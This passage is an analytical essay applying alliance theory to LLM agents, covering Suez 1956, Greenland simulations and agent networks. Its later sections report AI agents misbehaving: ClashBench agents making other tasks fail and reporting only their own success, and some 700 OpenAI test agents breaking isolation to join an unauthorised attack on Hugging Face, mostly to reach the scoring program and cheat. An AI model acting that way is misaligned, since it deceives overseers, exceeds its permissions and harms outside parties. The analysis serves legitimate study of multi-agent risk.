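The messages still show what agents will offer. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, which would rule out surprise attacks. The experiment provides little evidence of whether agents honour such offers, because hardly any games turned violent after the first round. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) is better suited to testing this. In each round of its diplomatic version, two nations exchange one short, non-binding message before they choose, so researchers can compare each choice with any promise the other side has already read. Neither nation knows when the relationship will end.

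Knowing when the game would end may also have affected whether players kept their promises in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues stopped their games in 1925 and told the players the final year in their prompts. O'Neill and colleagues' game continues until somebody wins, so no player can be sure which turn is the last. Its agents kept more of their agreements, as the theory predicts, but the two studies also differ in their models, rules and judges. Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines has a similar weakness. For a cleaner test, researchers could hide the final year from the players in half of the Diplomacy games and see whether France breaks fewer promises in the last few years of those games.

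## Holding allies back and limiting promises

An ally that fears entrapment can act before it has to choose between fighting and deserting its partner. It can try to stop its partner from taking the risk, or it can word its promise to exclude such risks. In the island crisis, A could press B to return the island, or it could have signed a treaty that excluded any territory B seized.

### When restraint works

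*Warring Friends* (Pressman, 2008) defines alliance restraint as one ally's diplomatic effort to stop another from starting or continuing a military policy. Restraint succeeds if the partner drops the policy, changes it or accepts a substitute. The restraining ally may threaten to withhold money, weapons or support, but it almost never threatens to attack its partner, which distinguishes restraint from deterring an enemy.

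Power alone does not explain which states succeed in restraining their allies. Pressman examines six American attempts to restrain Israel, from the Kennedy administration to 1991, and only those of 1973, 1977 and 1991 worked. Weaker allies sometimes restrain stronger ones. In 1954 the United States was willing to rescue French forces besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina only if Britain took part. Britain refused, and the United States did not intervene.

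According to Pressman, a strong ally has to use its power to restrain a partner, but often it only argues. It tends to use its power when it knows what its partner is planning, its own leaders agree, and restraint serves its most important security goals. It may also have to provide an alternative to the policy it opposes. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq attacked Israel, and the United States feared that Israeli retaliation would break up its coalition against Iraq. The United States combined threats with inducements and sent Patriot missile batteries to help defend Israeli cities, and Israel did not retaliate.

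Pressman's doctoral thesis had put more weight on communication. Pressman (2002), in *Leashes or lemmings?*, attributed success to a combination of capabilities, interests and communication. A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Suppose that B expects to gain *g* by seizing the island and would lose *h* if A withdrew its support, and that B thinks A will do so with probability *q*. B holds back if

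*qh* > *g*

With *g* = 3 and *h* = 10, B has to believe that the chance *q* of A carrying out its threat is above 30%. A's power determines *h*, but *q* depends on whether A has a reason to carry out the threat and has made this clear. A powerful ally that only argues may therefore achieve nothing.

An ally can also restrain a partner that is under threat. *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014) uses a three-player model to show that a target's alliances affect both what a challenger demands and how the target responds, often in ways that lead to peace. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* cites it among several studies that suggest allies restrain each other's aggression. But when the partner is the victim, restraint can amount to abandonment, as when France restrained Czechoslovakia in 1938 by withdrawing the help it had promised.

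LLM agents may be hard to restrain, because no model in Payne's nuclear games ever chose a concession, even a symbolic one. Researchers could test this by scripting A's threats and varying *q* and *h* to see whether B ever gives the island back.

### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France threatened to take it back by force. President Eisenhower feared that an attack would inflame nationalism across the region and help the Soviet Union, and he spent three months looking for a diplomatic settlement.

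Meanwhile, Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would invade Egypt to give them a pretext to occupy the canal zone, as Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* recounts. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French air strikes followed within days. American officials had believed assurances from friends in those governments that no attack was imminent.

Pressman's conditions suggest why restraint failed at this stage. The United States did not know what its allies were planning, and it had relied on conferences and persuasion. Britain also did not expect to be punished. *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) describes how Harold Macmillan, the British finance minister, visited Washington in September. The American treasury secretary, George Humphrey, promised him nothing, but Macmillan went home confident that the Americans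 would help support the pound. In the terms used above, Britain's estimate of *q* was too low.

Once the fighting started, speculators sold pounds. The Bank of England had to spend its dollars to hold the exchange rate at $2.80, and it believed markets would expect a devaluation if its reserves fell below $2 billion. On 2 November the United Nations General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Britain agreed to the ceasefire on 6 November but kept its troops in Egypt. Humphrey answered requests for money by saying that Britain would get support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

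Macmillan would have to announce on 4 December that reserves had fallen below the $2 billion floor. On 3 December, the cabinet set 22 December as the deadline for a full withdrawal. Humphrey, who had been resisting a package of that size, then proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the International Monetary Fund at once and arrange a further $739 million in standby credit.

The withdrawal is better evidence than the ceasefire that American pressure restrained its allies. On 5 November the Soviet Union threatened to retaliate against London and Paris with weapons of mass destruction, so American pressure was not the only reason to stop fighting the next day. By December the danger of a wider war had eased, and American financial help explicitly depended on withdrawing the troops.

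The United States had leverage over Britain because Britain needed dollars. Britain did not need American soldiers in Egypt, and the NATO treaty did not oblige the United States to send any. An ally can therefore restrain a partner by withholding something unrelated to the war. Macmillan tried to weaken the threat by warning, through emissaries, that failing to support the pound could hand communism a victory. He was in effect arguing that the United States would hurt itself by carrying out its threat, but Humphrey was unmoved.

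Restraint can also make an ally fear abandonment, as Snyder's trade-off predicts. Many historians link Suez to France's later drive for its own nuclear weapons and greater independence from Washington. Britain instead worked to rebuild its close relationship with the United States.

### Writing limits into the promise

Restraint depends on A discovering B's plan in time, whereas a conditional commitment sets limits in advance, which may also make the remaining promise easier to keep. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, studied treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and argued that democratic leaders are careful about what they sign because they suffer more for breaking their word. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require members to consult in future rather than commit them in advance to fight. A state's good record of keeping promises may therefore partly reflect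 how little it has promised.

| Limit | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defence only | NATO members promise help against an armed attack | Allies may disagree about who started the war |
| Consultation | NATO members consult when one of them feels threatened | The war may be lost before the talks end |
| Geography | NATO's defence promise covers Europe, Turkey, North America and islands in the North Atlantic | An enemy can see where the promise stops |
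| Deliberate ambiguity | The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan | The ally and the enemy may interpret it differently |

A defence-only clause is aimed directly at entrapment, because it withdraws A's support if B attacks first. It also reduces moral hazard if B believes that A will apply it. But someone has to decide who attacked first, and both allies have a stake in that decision.

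A duty to consult lets A object before it has to fight, but it helps only if A actually objects. Austria-Hungary consulted Germany in July 1914, and Germany responded with the "blank cheque," a promise of unconditional support.

Geographic limits are easier to apply because no one has to decide who is to blame. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, NATO's defence clause did not apply, because the islands are in the South Atlantic.

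A state can try to restrain its ally and its enemy at once by being ambiguous about what it will do. Pressman contrasts alliance restraint with what Timothy Crawford calls pivotal deterrence, in which a state obscures which side it would take so that neither dares to attack. Suppose A's ally B and B's enemy C both think A will help B with probability *p*. C gains 4 by attacking if A stays out and loses 6 if A fights, so C is deterred when *p* is above 0.4. B gains 3 from a provocation if A helps and loses 5 if A does not, so B is deterred when *p* is below 0.625. Any *p* between 0.4 and 0.625 restrains both.

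That range may not exist. If B would lose only 1 when left alone, it takes the risk whenever *p* is above 0.25, and no value of *p* both restrains B and deters C. The policy also fails if B and C interpret the same words differently. If C puts the chance of help at 30% and B puts it at 70%, C attacks and B provokes. Different language models might easily disagree this much about a vague treaty, so researchers should ask each agent for its estimate before the crisis begins.

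### What a clause is worth

The earlier formula for A's expected loss can show what a limit is worth. In the starting case, abandonment costs A 50 points and entrapment costs it 100. Suppose that a defence-only clause reduces the chance of entrapment from 0.3*s*² to 0.1*s*², where *s* is the strength of A's commitment. It also adds 0.05 to the chance of abandonment, because A may wrongly blame B for a war or use the clause as an excuse. These numbers are again only an illustration. The expected loss becomes

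*L*(*s*) = 50[0.4(1 − *s*) + 0.05] + 100(0.1*s*²) = 22.5 − 20*s* + 10*s*²

This falls all the way to *s* = 1, where it is 12.5.

| Promise | *s* | Chance of abandonment | Chance of entrapment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause, best commitment | 1/3 | 27% | 3% | 16.7 |
| Clause, same commitment | 1/3 | 32% | 1% | 16.9 |
| Clause, best commitment | 1 | 5% | 10% | 12.5 |

Adding the clause and changing nothing else leaves A slightly worse off. A gains only by also committing fully, which the clause makes safe enough to do. Its risk of entrapment then rises from 3% to 10%, but its risk of abandonment falls much further. At full commitment, the clause is worth having as long as it raises the chance of abandonment by less than about 13 percentage points.

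### Do exceptions invite tests?

Critics of limited promises argue that an enemy will attack wherever the promise does not apply. The standard example is a January 1950 speech in which US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a Pacific defensive perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June. Critics blamed the speech, although historians still dispute how much it influenced the decision to invade.

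The formula above leaves out this danger because it holds C's behaviour fixed. If the clause makes crises a third more frequent, A's loss rises from 12.5 to 16.7 and the whole gain disappears.

C is more likely to test a promise if it can trigger an exception on its own. It can exploit a geographic limit by choosing where to attack. A defence-only clause is harder to exploit because it depends on B's conduct, so C would have to provoke B into firing first or fake an attack by B. Germany tried this in 1939 by staging a fake Polish raid on a German radio station, but Britain and France still declared war.

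*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* argues that a partner that doubts its ally is less likely to escalate, so more tests need not lead to more wars. But if the crises stay small because B gives in, A's losses will understate the clause's effect on B.

### Promises that depend on the partner's code

Software agents might be able to make a kind of conditional promise that states cannot. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

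Allies that can read each other's code could solve the problem of the last crisis. In the earlier example, where an ally loses a net 2 by giving help and gains 5 by receiving it, two selfish allies desert each other in the final crisis. But if each submits a program that helps only when the partner's program is identical to itself, both programs help and each ally gains 3. If A submits any other program, B's program doesn't help and A gets 0 at best, so neither ally gains by switching. Two programs that always desert are also stable, so reading code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

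Requiring identical programs is impractical, since one extra space would end the alliance. Barasz and colleagues, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two such programs will both find the proof rather than wait for each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead. Each program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 levels, and each program in the chain copies the cooperative choice from the one it simulated.

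In an alliance, A's program could check whether B's program ever seizes territory first, and commit A to help only if it does not. A would then know before signing whether B is reckless. Eisenhower's government could not check its allies' plans this way.

These results apply poorly to language models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and reading them does not reveal a rule such as "never attack first". Companies also keep the weights of many models secret. A could read B's instructions, but these do not determine what B will do. Simulation is more practical if A can run a copy of B's model. However, a model may answer the same question differently each time, and A can run only a limited number of simulations. The simulated crisis may also differ from the real one in ways that change B's choice.

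Even if A understood B's code perfectly, it would still need proof that B is running that code and that B's principal cannot change it during the crisis. If C can read A's program too, C will know the exact limits of A's promise.

A more modest design would put the promise in a small, conventional program outside the model. The program might hold a deposit and pay it to B if A fails to send help. Both sides could read the program, and the models would still make the other decisions. But the program would need a reliable source for facts such as who fired first, because it could not determine them itself.

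### When the strongest ally is the threat

Allies find it hardest to restrain the member they depend on most. In the simplest model in Adl and Williams, the United States can offer Denmark a partnership over Greenland or apply pressure, and Denmark can accept or resist. Pressure is better for the United States whatever Denmark does. Under pressure, Denmark gets a payoff of 1 by accepting and 0 by resisting, so it gives in when acting alone.

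The other allies could support Denmark, but an invented example shows why they might not. If *n* others join the effort, an ally that also joins gets *n* + 1 − 4. The first part is the benefit, which grows by one point with each participant, and the 4 is the punishment it can expect. An ally that stays out gets 0.5*n*, half the benefit that the others create, and escapes punishment. Joining is better if

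*n* + 1 − 4 > 0.5*n*, which is the same as *n* > 6

An ally therefore joins only if it expects more than six others to join. An ally that joins alone gets −3, so it stays out if it expects the others to stay out. With twelve allies, there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone stays out and gets 0 points and one where everyone joins and gets 8 points each. The allies may therefore all stay out even if they all want to resist.

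Conditional promises can protect allies from acting alone. For example, eight allies might each pledge to act only if at least seven others do. But a coalition of exactly eight is fragile. If the strongest member wins over just one of them, the other seven become indifferent between staying and leaving, and if another then leaves, the remaining six do better by leaving too. The strongest member can also threaten harsher punishment, and each extra point of punishment raises the threshold by two allies.

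Adl and Williams's own enforcement model also has a tipping point, but its payoffs differ from those in the example above. The allies that join share a fixed cost, and an ally that stays out suffers more shame as more of the others join. Staying out therefore becomes less attractive as the coalition grows, whereas in the example it becomes more attractive.

### The Greenland simulation

Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games in which eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, took turns in the six roles. In each of a game's five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, from conceding to military posturing. They measured escalation as the share of moves that were military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric or a threat to leave the alliance.

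| Version of the game (English prompts) | Escalatory moves |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.7% |
| American acquisition presented as a real possibility | 28.6% |
| Emphasis on international law and self-determination | 10.9% |
| Russia in its ordinary role | 22.2% |
| Russia instructed to act as a spoiler | 16.1% |

The first three rows compare framings, and the last two compare Russia's roles across all framings. Every model became more aggressive under the coercion framing. On an index that also counts lies and broken norms, the increase ranged from 0.015 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.183 for Kimi K2.6.

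Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing can largely offset coercion, but they base this on comparing games with the legal framing to games with the coercion framing. A fourth condition, which mixed the framings, is a better test. If the games were divided evenly among the conditions and between Russia's two roles, the published averages imply that about 26% of moves in that condition were escalatory, which is close to the rate for coercion alone. If the mixed prompts contained both messages in full, the legal message did little to offset the threat.

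The spoiler result contradicted the prediction that a disruptive Russia would increase escalation. Adl and Williams suggest that an obvious spoiler may have united the other players around restraint and appeals to institutions. But the escalation rate combines all six roles and does not distinguish American threats from allied resistance to them, so a lower rate could mean that the United States applied less pressure or that its allies resisted less.

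The simulation also cannot test the enforcement threshold properly, because a single agent plays NATO, whereas in the theory many members each wait to see what the others will do. Games that opened with military posturing did tend to escalate further. A tipping point would produce this pattern, but so would models that are aggressive throughout.

A more basic problem is that Adl and Williams classify only 2,185 of the 3,615 stored game files as containing genuine model responses. A stand-in program produced 1,160, and the origin of the other 270 is uncertain. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as genuine, so the main results use only the English ones. Even that sample includes 317 games from the stand-in program and 70 of uncertain origin, together about 15% of the sample. The software also recorded a cooperative offer when a call to a model failed, though the model had not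 chosen it.

This matters most for the finding that the United States sometimes won concessions without coercion. It did so in 58 of the 3,080 games without failed calls, but 49 of those were in Danish or Chinese. The stand-in program may therefore be the main source of the successful strategy that Adl and Williams attribute to DeepSeek, an identical sequence of five moves in 32 games.

Adl and Williams's estimates of what each model values are also uncertain. One parameter measures how much a model dislikes contradicting its earlier commitments, which could affect whether it keeps a promise. The estimate was positive for all eight models in the English sample, but when they tested the method on artificial data with known answers, the average error for this parameter was larger than its entire range.

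Researchers could test the threshold directly by giving each ally its own agent and telling each agent how many others had already pledged to resist. In the example with a threshold of six, agents that followed the payoffs would refuse when five others had pledged and join when seven had. Researchers could then raise the punishment by one point and see whether the agents waited for two more allies to pledge.

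## Networks of deployed agents: where the comparison with alliances holds

Most of the agents described so far were playing a game, so nobody was hurt when they deserted an ally. Companies and armed forces now give agents real work, and some of these agents rely on one another's help. Scholars developed alliance theory for states, so whether agents can entrap or abandon one another depends on how well their situation fits the theory's premises.

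### Five premises

The theory assumes that allies have partly different interests and that no outside authority makes them keep their word. Keeping a promise requires some sacrifice, and each ally is free to leave the alliance. The ally that decides whether to fight also bears the losses if it decides badly.

An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates why the cost of help matters. LLM agents competed for cheap hours on a shared resource and could issue guarantees to one another. Two of the agents tended to form a monopolistic coalition when a guarantee was free, but formed only a temporary alliance when it cost $80.

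| Premise | Copies of one model in one company | Agents of two firms with a mutual-aid agreement | Decision-support systems of allied militaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly different interests | Only because their tasks differ | Yes | Yes, between the governments |
| No outside enforcer | No, the company can step in | Partly, because courts act months later | Yes |
| Costly promises | Rarely, since they seldom promise anything | Yes | Yes, for the governments |
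| Freedom to leave | No | Yes, for the firms | Yes, for the governments |
| The decider bears the loss | No, the company does | No, the firms and outsiders do | Yes if the government decides, no if the software does |

### Copies working for one company

Even copies of one model working for the same company can interfere with each other's work. *EAIR* (2026) simulated agents in one organisation that each made payments within their own approval limits. Together, the payments could exceed the organisation's cap even if all the agents had the same goals. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

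Separate tasks can also produce a real conflict. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent's job needed something another task was already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and made the existing one fail. One agent cancelled a team's regular meeting to free the room for a client, then reported only that it had booked the client meeting. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

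These agents had promised nothing to whoever was using the resource, so they did not abandon an ally. The existing task was also an ordinary program or booking, not another agent. The study does show that working on the same system does not make an agent protect other work there. But a company can solve the problem in ways that allied states cannot, by scheduling the tasks, isolating them from one another, or removing an agent's power to stop a task it did not start.

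### Whether 700 agents entrapped one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of their hacking ability. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI shared the records with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model.

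A few agents started the attack, and more than 90% of the 533 agents in contact while it was growing joined it. This resembles entrapment on a large scale, but an agent was entrapped only if it joined because of a promise and would otherwise have stayed out.

The motives Wijk and colleagues report suggest a different explanation. They had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could list several motives for each.

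| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or gain access to the program that scored the test | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

At most three of the 100 agents joined without any interest in the scoring program. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and joined because the attack might help them cheat. Most of the agents were like states that enter a war for their own reasons.

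Other agents still influenced them. Some relied on discoveries that others had shared, and one justified continuing partly by saying that its "peers" were doing it. This is closer to a crowd effect than to an alliance. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied a much milder example, in which agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent's response depended on how many contacts it had as well as the proportion who had shared, so a test with three other agents may not predict what the same agent will do among three hundred.

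A few exchanges within the group came closer to alliance politics. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could help the rest. One of them tried to delay, but apparently went ahead after another pressed it to honour its commitment. However, it believed that it had already spoiled its own chances, so it had little to lose by keeping its promise.

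All these agents also had the same principal, OpenAI, which had not authorised the attack. The failure was in the agents' relationship with OpenAI, which alliance theory does little to explain. The losses fell on OpenAI and on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

The evidence on motives is limited because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the AI model's classifications carefully, and because an agent's written reasons may not be why it acted. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated another agent's request as an instruction. A better test would give the same agents the same opportunity without telling them that others had taken it.

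### Two firms and a false alarm

Agents of two different firms fit the theory much better. In a hypothetical example, firms A and B both use a payment company, C, and have agreed to help each other against cyberattacks. If one firm's security agent identifies an attacker, the other firm's agent must block that attacker within ten seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A faulty update makes C's servers send B thousands of failed logins |
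| 2 seconds | B's agent mistakes this for an attack and blocks C |
| 3 seconds | B's agent asks A's agent to block C too |
| 13 seconds | A's time to respond runs out |
| 5 minutes | A security engineer at A can first look at the case |

A's agent does not know that the alarm is false. The next table gives A's losses in thousands of dollars, before any penalty for breaking the agreement.

| | B is right about C | B is wrong about C |
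|---|---|---|
| A blocks C | 10 | 50 |
| A refuses | 90 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that B is right. Without an agreement, A does better to block C if

10*p* + 50(1 − *p*) < 90*p*, which is the same as *p* > 0.38

If A must pay B 20 for refusing, A's expected loss from refusing rises to 90*p* + 20, and blocking C is better for A whenever *p* is above 0.23. The agreement therefore changes A's choice when *p* is between 0.23 and 0.38. If three in ten such alarms have been right, blocking has an expected loss of 38, compared with 27 for refusing without a penalty and 47 for refusing with one. A then blocks C only because it promised to, and B's hasty conduct created the crisis, so B has entrapped A. If B's agent raises the alarm more readily because it expects A to back it, the case also meets the stricter definition of entrapment.

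The risk of abandonment comes from the three alarms in ten that are correct. If A's agent refuses every request it cannot verify, B will face those attacks alone. The agent may have good reason to be cautious, since an attacker could forge a request from B. But refusing still counts as abandonment, because A was able to block C. B may then end the agreement, even though A would have been right to refuse seven times out of ten.

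As a middle course, A's agent could slow C's traffic for five minutes until the engineer can look. Suppose A then loses 25 if B is right, because part of the attack gets through, and 10 if B is wrong. The expected loss is 14.5, or 34.5 if A still has to pay the penalty, and both are lower than the 38 for blocking. The firms could write this option into the agreement as a conditional commitment.

Rubin argues that a state is justified in breaking a defence pact if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon, and if it cannot reduce that risk by voicing its concerns. This suggests another step for A's agent, which can voice its concerns in well under a second by asking B's agent for the evidence. If B's agent only repeats the demand, A has a stronger case for refusing.

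### Who pays for the mistake

If A blocks C by mistake, A loses 50 in sales. Suppose that C loses another 200 because A's customers can no longer pay through it. C never signed the agreement, and A's calculation leaves its loss out. Counting that loss, and ignoring the penalty because it only moves money from A to B, blocking is better only if

10*p* + 250(1 − *p*) < 90*p*, which is the same as *p* > 0.76

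The agreement lowers A's threshold from 0.38 to 0.23, although the full losses would justify raising it to 0.76. States at war also harm outsiders, but an invaded state can fight back at once, whereas C may not learn for hours who blocked it or why.

C could sue, but the law is unsettled. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no technical legal system yet allocates liability between organisations' agents in real time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. C might have to show whether the fault lay in B's model, B's instructions or A's decision to trust B.

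*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes corporate law as a precedent, because it holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of dividing the blame among employees. The precedent would work well for copies inside one company but is harder to apply to A and B, which remain separate firms. *How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that holding principals accountable is not enough, since agents make decisions that their principals cannot fully control.

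The largest difference from alliance theory is that neither agent loses anything itself. A government that expects to suffer in a war has a reason to ask whether its ally is right. A's agent has that reason only if its designers supply it. An agent told to honour the agreement may block C however weak the evidence is, and one told never to disrupt customers may fail to help B in a real attack. The firms would need to give their agents the losses in the tables, including C's, and then test whether the agents act on them.

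### Allied militaries

A decision-support system sorts information for commanders and suggests what they might do. When allied militaries use such systems, all five premises still apply to their governments. The systems affect the alliance by changing what each government believes and how long it has to decide, but they have no alliance of their own.

Allies whose systems disagree can come to suspect each other. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* warns that if allies' systems cannot exchange data, commanders may base decisions on old or irrelevant information. Suppose that ally B's system classifies an explosion at a port as an attack, while ally A's system, which lacks B's sensor data, classifies it as an accident. A sends no help, and B thinks A is looking for an excuse, although A would have helped if it had seen the same data.

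Speed makes such disagreements harder to resolve. Drawing on expert interviews and a workshop, Kunertova (2026) found in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that fast, opaque systems leave more room for misperception. A system failure may also be hard to tell from enemy interference, which matters when an ally asks for help against an attack. She does not think AI creates fundamentally new weaknesses, and she expects escalation to depend on the damage done, whether or not the weapon uses AI.

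Kunertova recommends that NATO agree on escalation thresholds and delegate command authority in advance for crises that leave little time. This would reduce the risk of abandonment, because an ally under attack would not have to wait for a debate, but it would increase the risk of entrapment, because governments would have less chance to ask whether the ally had provoked the attack. Snyder's trade-off therefore applies to the design of these rules. NATO could limit the delegated powers to milder measures. When workshop participants considered a drone attack in the Baltic region, they preferred diplomatic action and electronic warfare to missile strikes.

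Allies may also make decisions at different speeds. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, argues that the American emphasis on fast decisions tends to give less weight to shared multinational norms. If American commanders can act within minutes and their allies need hours to consult, the Americans may make the important choice before the allies have finished consulting. The allies would then risk entrapment even if the United States had no wish to exploit them.

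Smaller partners could draw in larger ones too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers wars in which great powers support opposite sides, and warns that an autonomous weapon might misidentify a target or strike a great power's forces. It also notes that AI could improve early warning. These are forecasts, and no case yet shows an AI system pulling a state into an ally's war.

### Speed and chains of promises

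Crises among agents can unfold much faster than crises among states. In 1914, almost five weeks passed between the assassination in Sarajevo and Germany's declaration of war on Russia, while the false alarm at firm B takes thirteen seconds. Hammond and colleagues compare fast-moving agents to the trading programs involved in the 2010 "flash crash", when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Speed can also help allies, since agents can exchange evidence faster than diplomats can.

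The danger grows when promises form a chain. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a branching process to study when one compromised agent can start an outbreak, and the same method works for false alarms. Suppose every firm that blocks C asks four new partners to block it too, and each agrees with probability *q*. Each block then leads to an average of 4*q* more blocks.

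If *q* is 0.2, each block leads to an average of 0.8 more, and the false alarm dies out after reaching an average of five firms, including the one that started it. If *q* is 0.3, each block leads to an average of 1.2 more, and after ten rounds of requests an average of 32 firms have blocked C. At ten seconds a round, this takes 100 seconds, before any engineer has looked at the case. A small change in how readily each agent helps its partner can therefore determine whether a mistake stays local. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses for such systems, similar to the trading halts regulators use in a market crash.

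### Partners that make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that each agent judges the alarm independently, but agents built on the same model may not. Suppose one false alarm in five deceives every agent in the network, and the other four deceive none. The average chance of agreement is still 0.2, but one false alarm in five now spreads to every firm.

Shared errors also make an ally's second opinion less useful. Suppose again that three alarms in ten are right, and that A's agent examines B's evidence before acting and confirms 90% of the real attacks. If its errors are independent of B's, it also confirms 20% of the false alarms, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 30% to 66%. If it tends to make the same mistakes as B's agent, it might confirm 80% of the false alarms. The chance then rises only to 33%, and at that level A still blocks C only because of the agreement.

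Several studies have found that models do fail together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between errors was 0.68 for agents using the same model and 0.40 for agents using different ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The effective number of independent opinions among *N* agents with correlation *ρ* is

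*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten agents with the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten with different models about 2.2. Other measures suggest that using models from different suppliers adds less independence than this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

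These figures come from forecasting, and security alarms may differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a reason to expect the same problem with alarms. It argues that if one model builds, defends and tests software, it will tend to miss the same weaknesses at each stage. A and B should therefore measure how often their agents wrongly confirm each other's alarms, because they can't work this out from the names of the companies that supply their models.

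### Copies, replacements and human control

States fear abandonment because it may mean conquest. In a network of agents, the fear belongs to the firm that owns the agent. The agent itself has no comparable stake, since the firm can shut it down and start another copy. Copying also changes what a partner can learn from past conduct. If one copy of A's agent deserts B, B has good evidence about other copies with the same model and instructions, better than one crisis usually gives about a government. But A can replace the model overnight, and the old agent's record is then a poor guide to the new one. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that others can track their reputations. An identifier would be useful to an ally only if it changed whenever the model or its instructions did.

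A principal can also overrule its agent, while states have no higher authority to overrule them. An engineer at A could refuse B's request even after A's agent had accepted it. This protects A from entrapment but makes its promise to B less certain. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if people cannot intervene, which gives principals a reason to remove human control. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was an extreme case, built to ensure nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

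The right to overrule an agent helps little if nobody has time to exercise it well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to stop it, but they trusted the system. At firm A, nobody can review a request in ten seconds. Firm A could instead let its agent take only reversible steps, such as slowing C's traffic, and require the engineer's approval for anything that lasts longer than five minutes.
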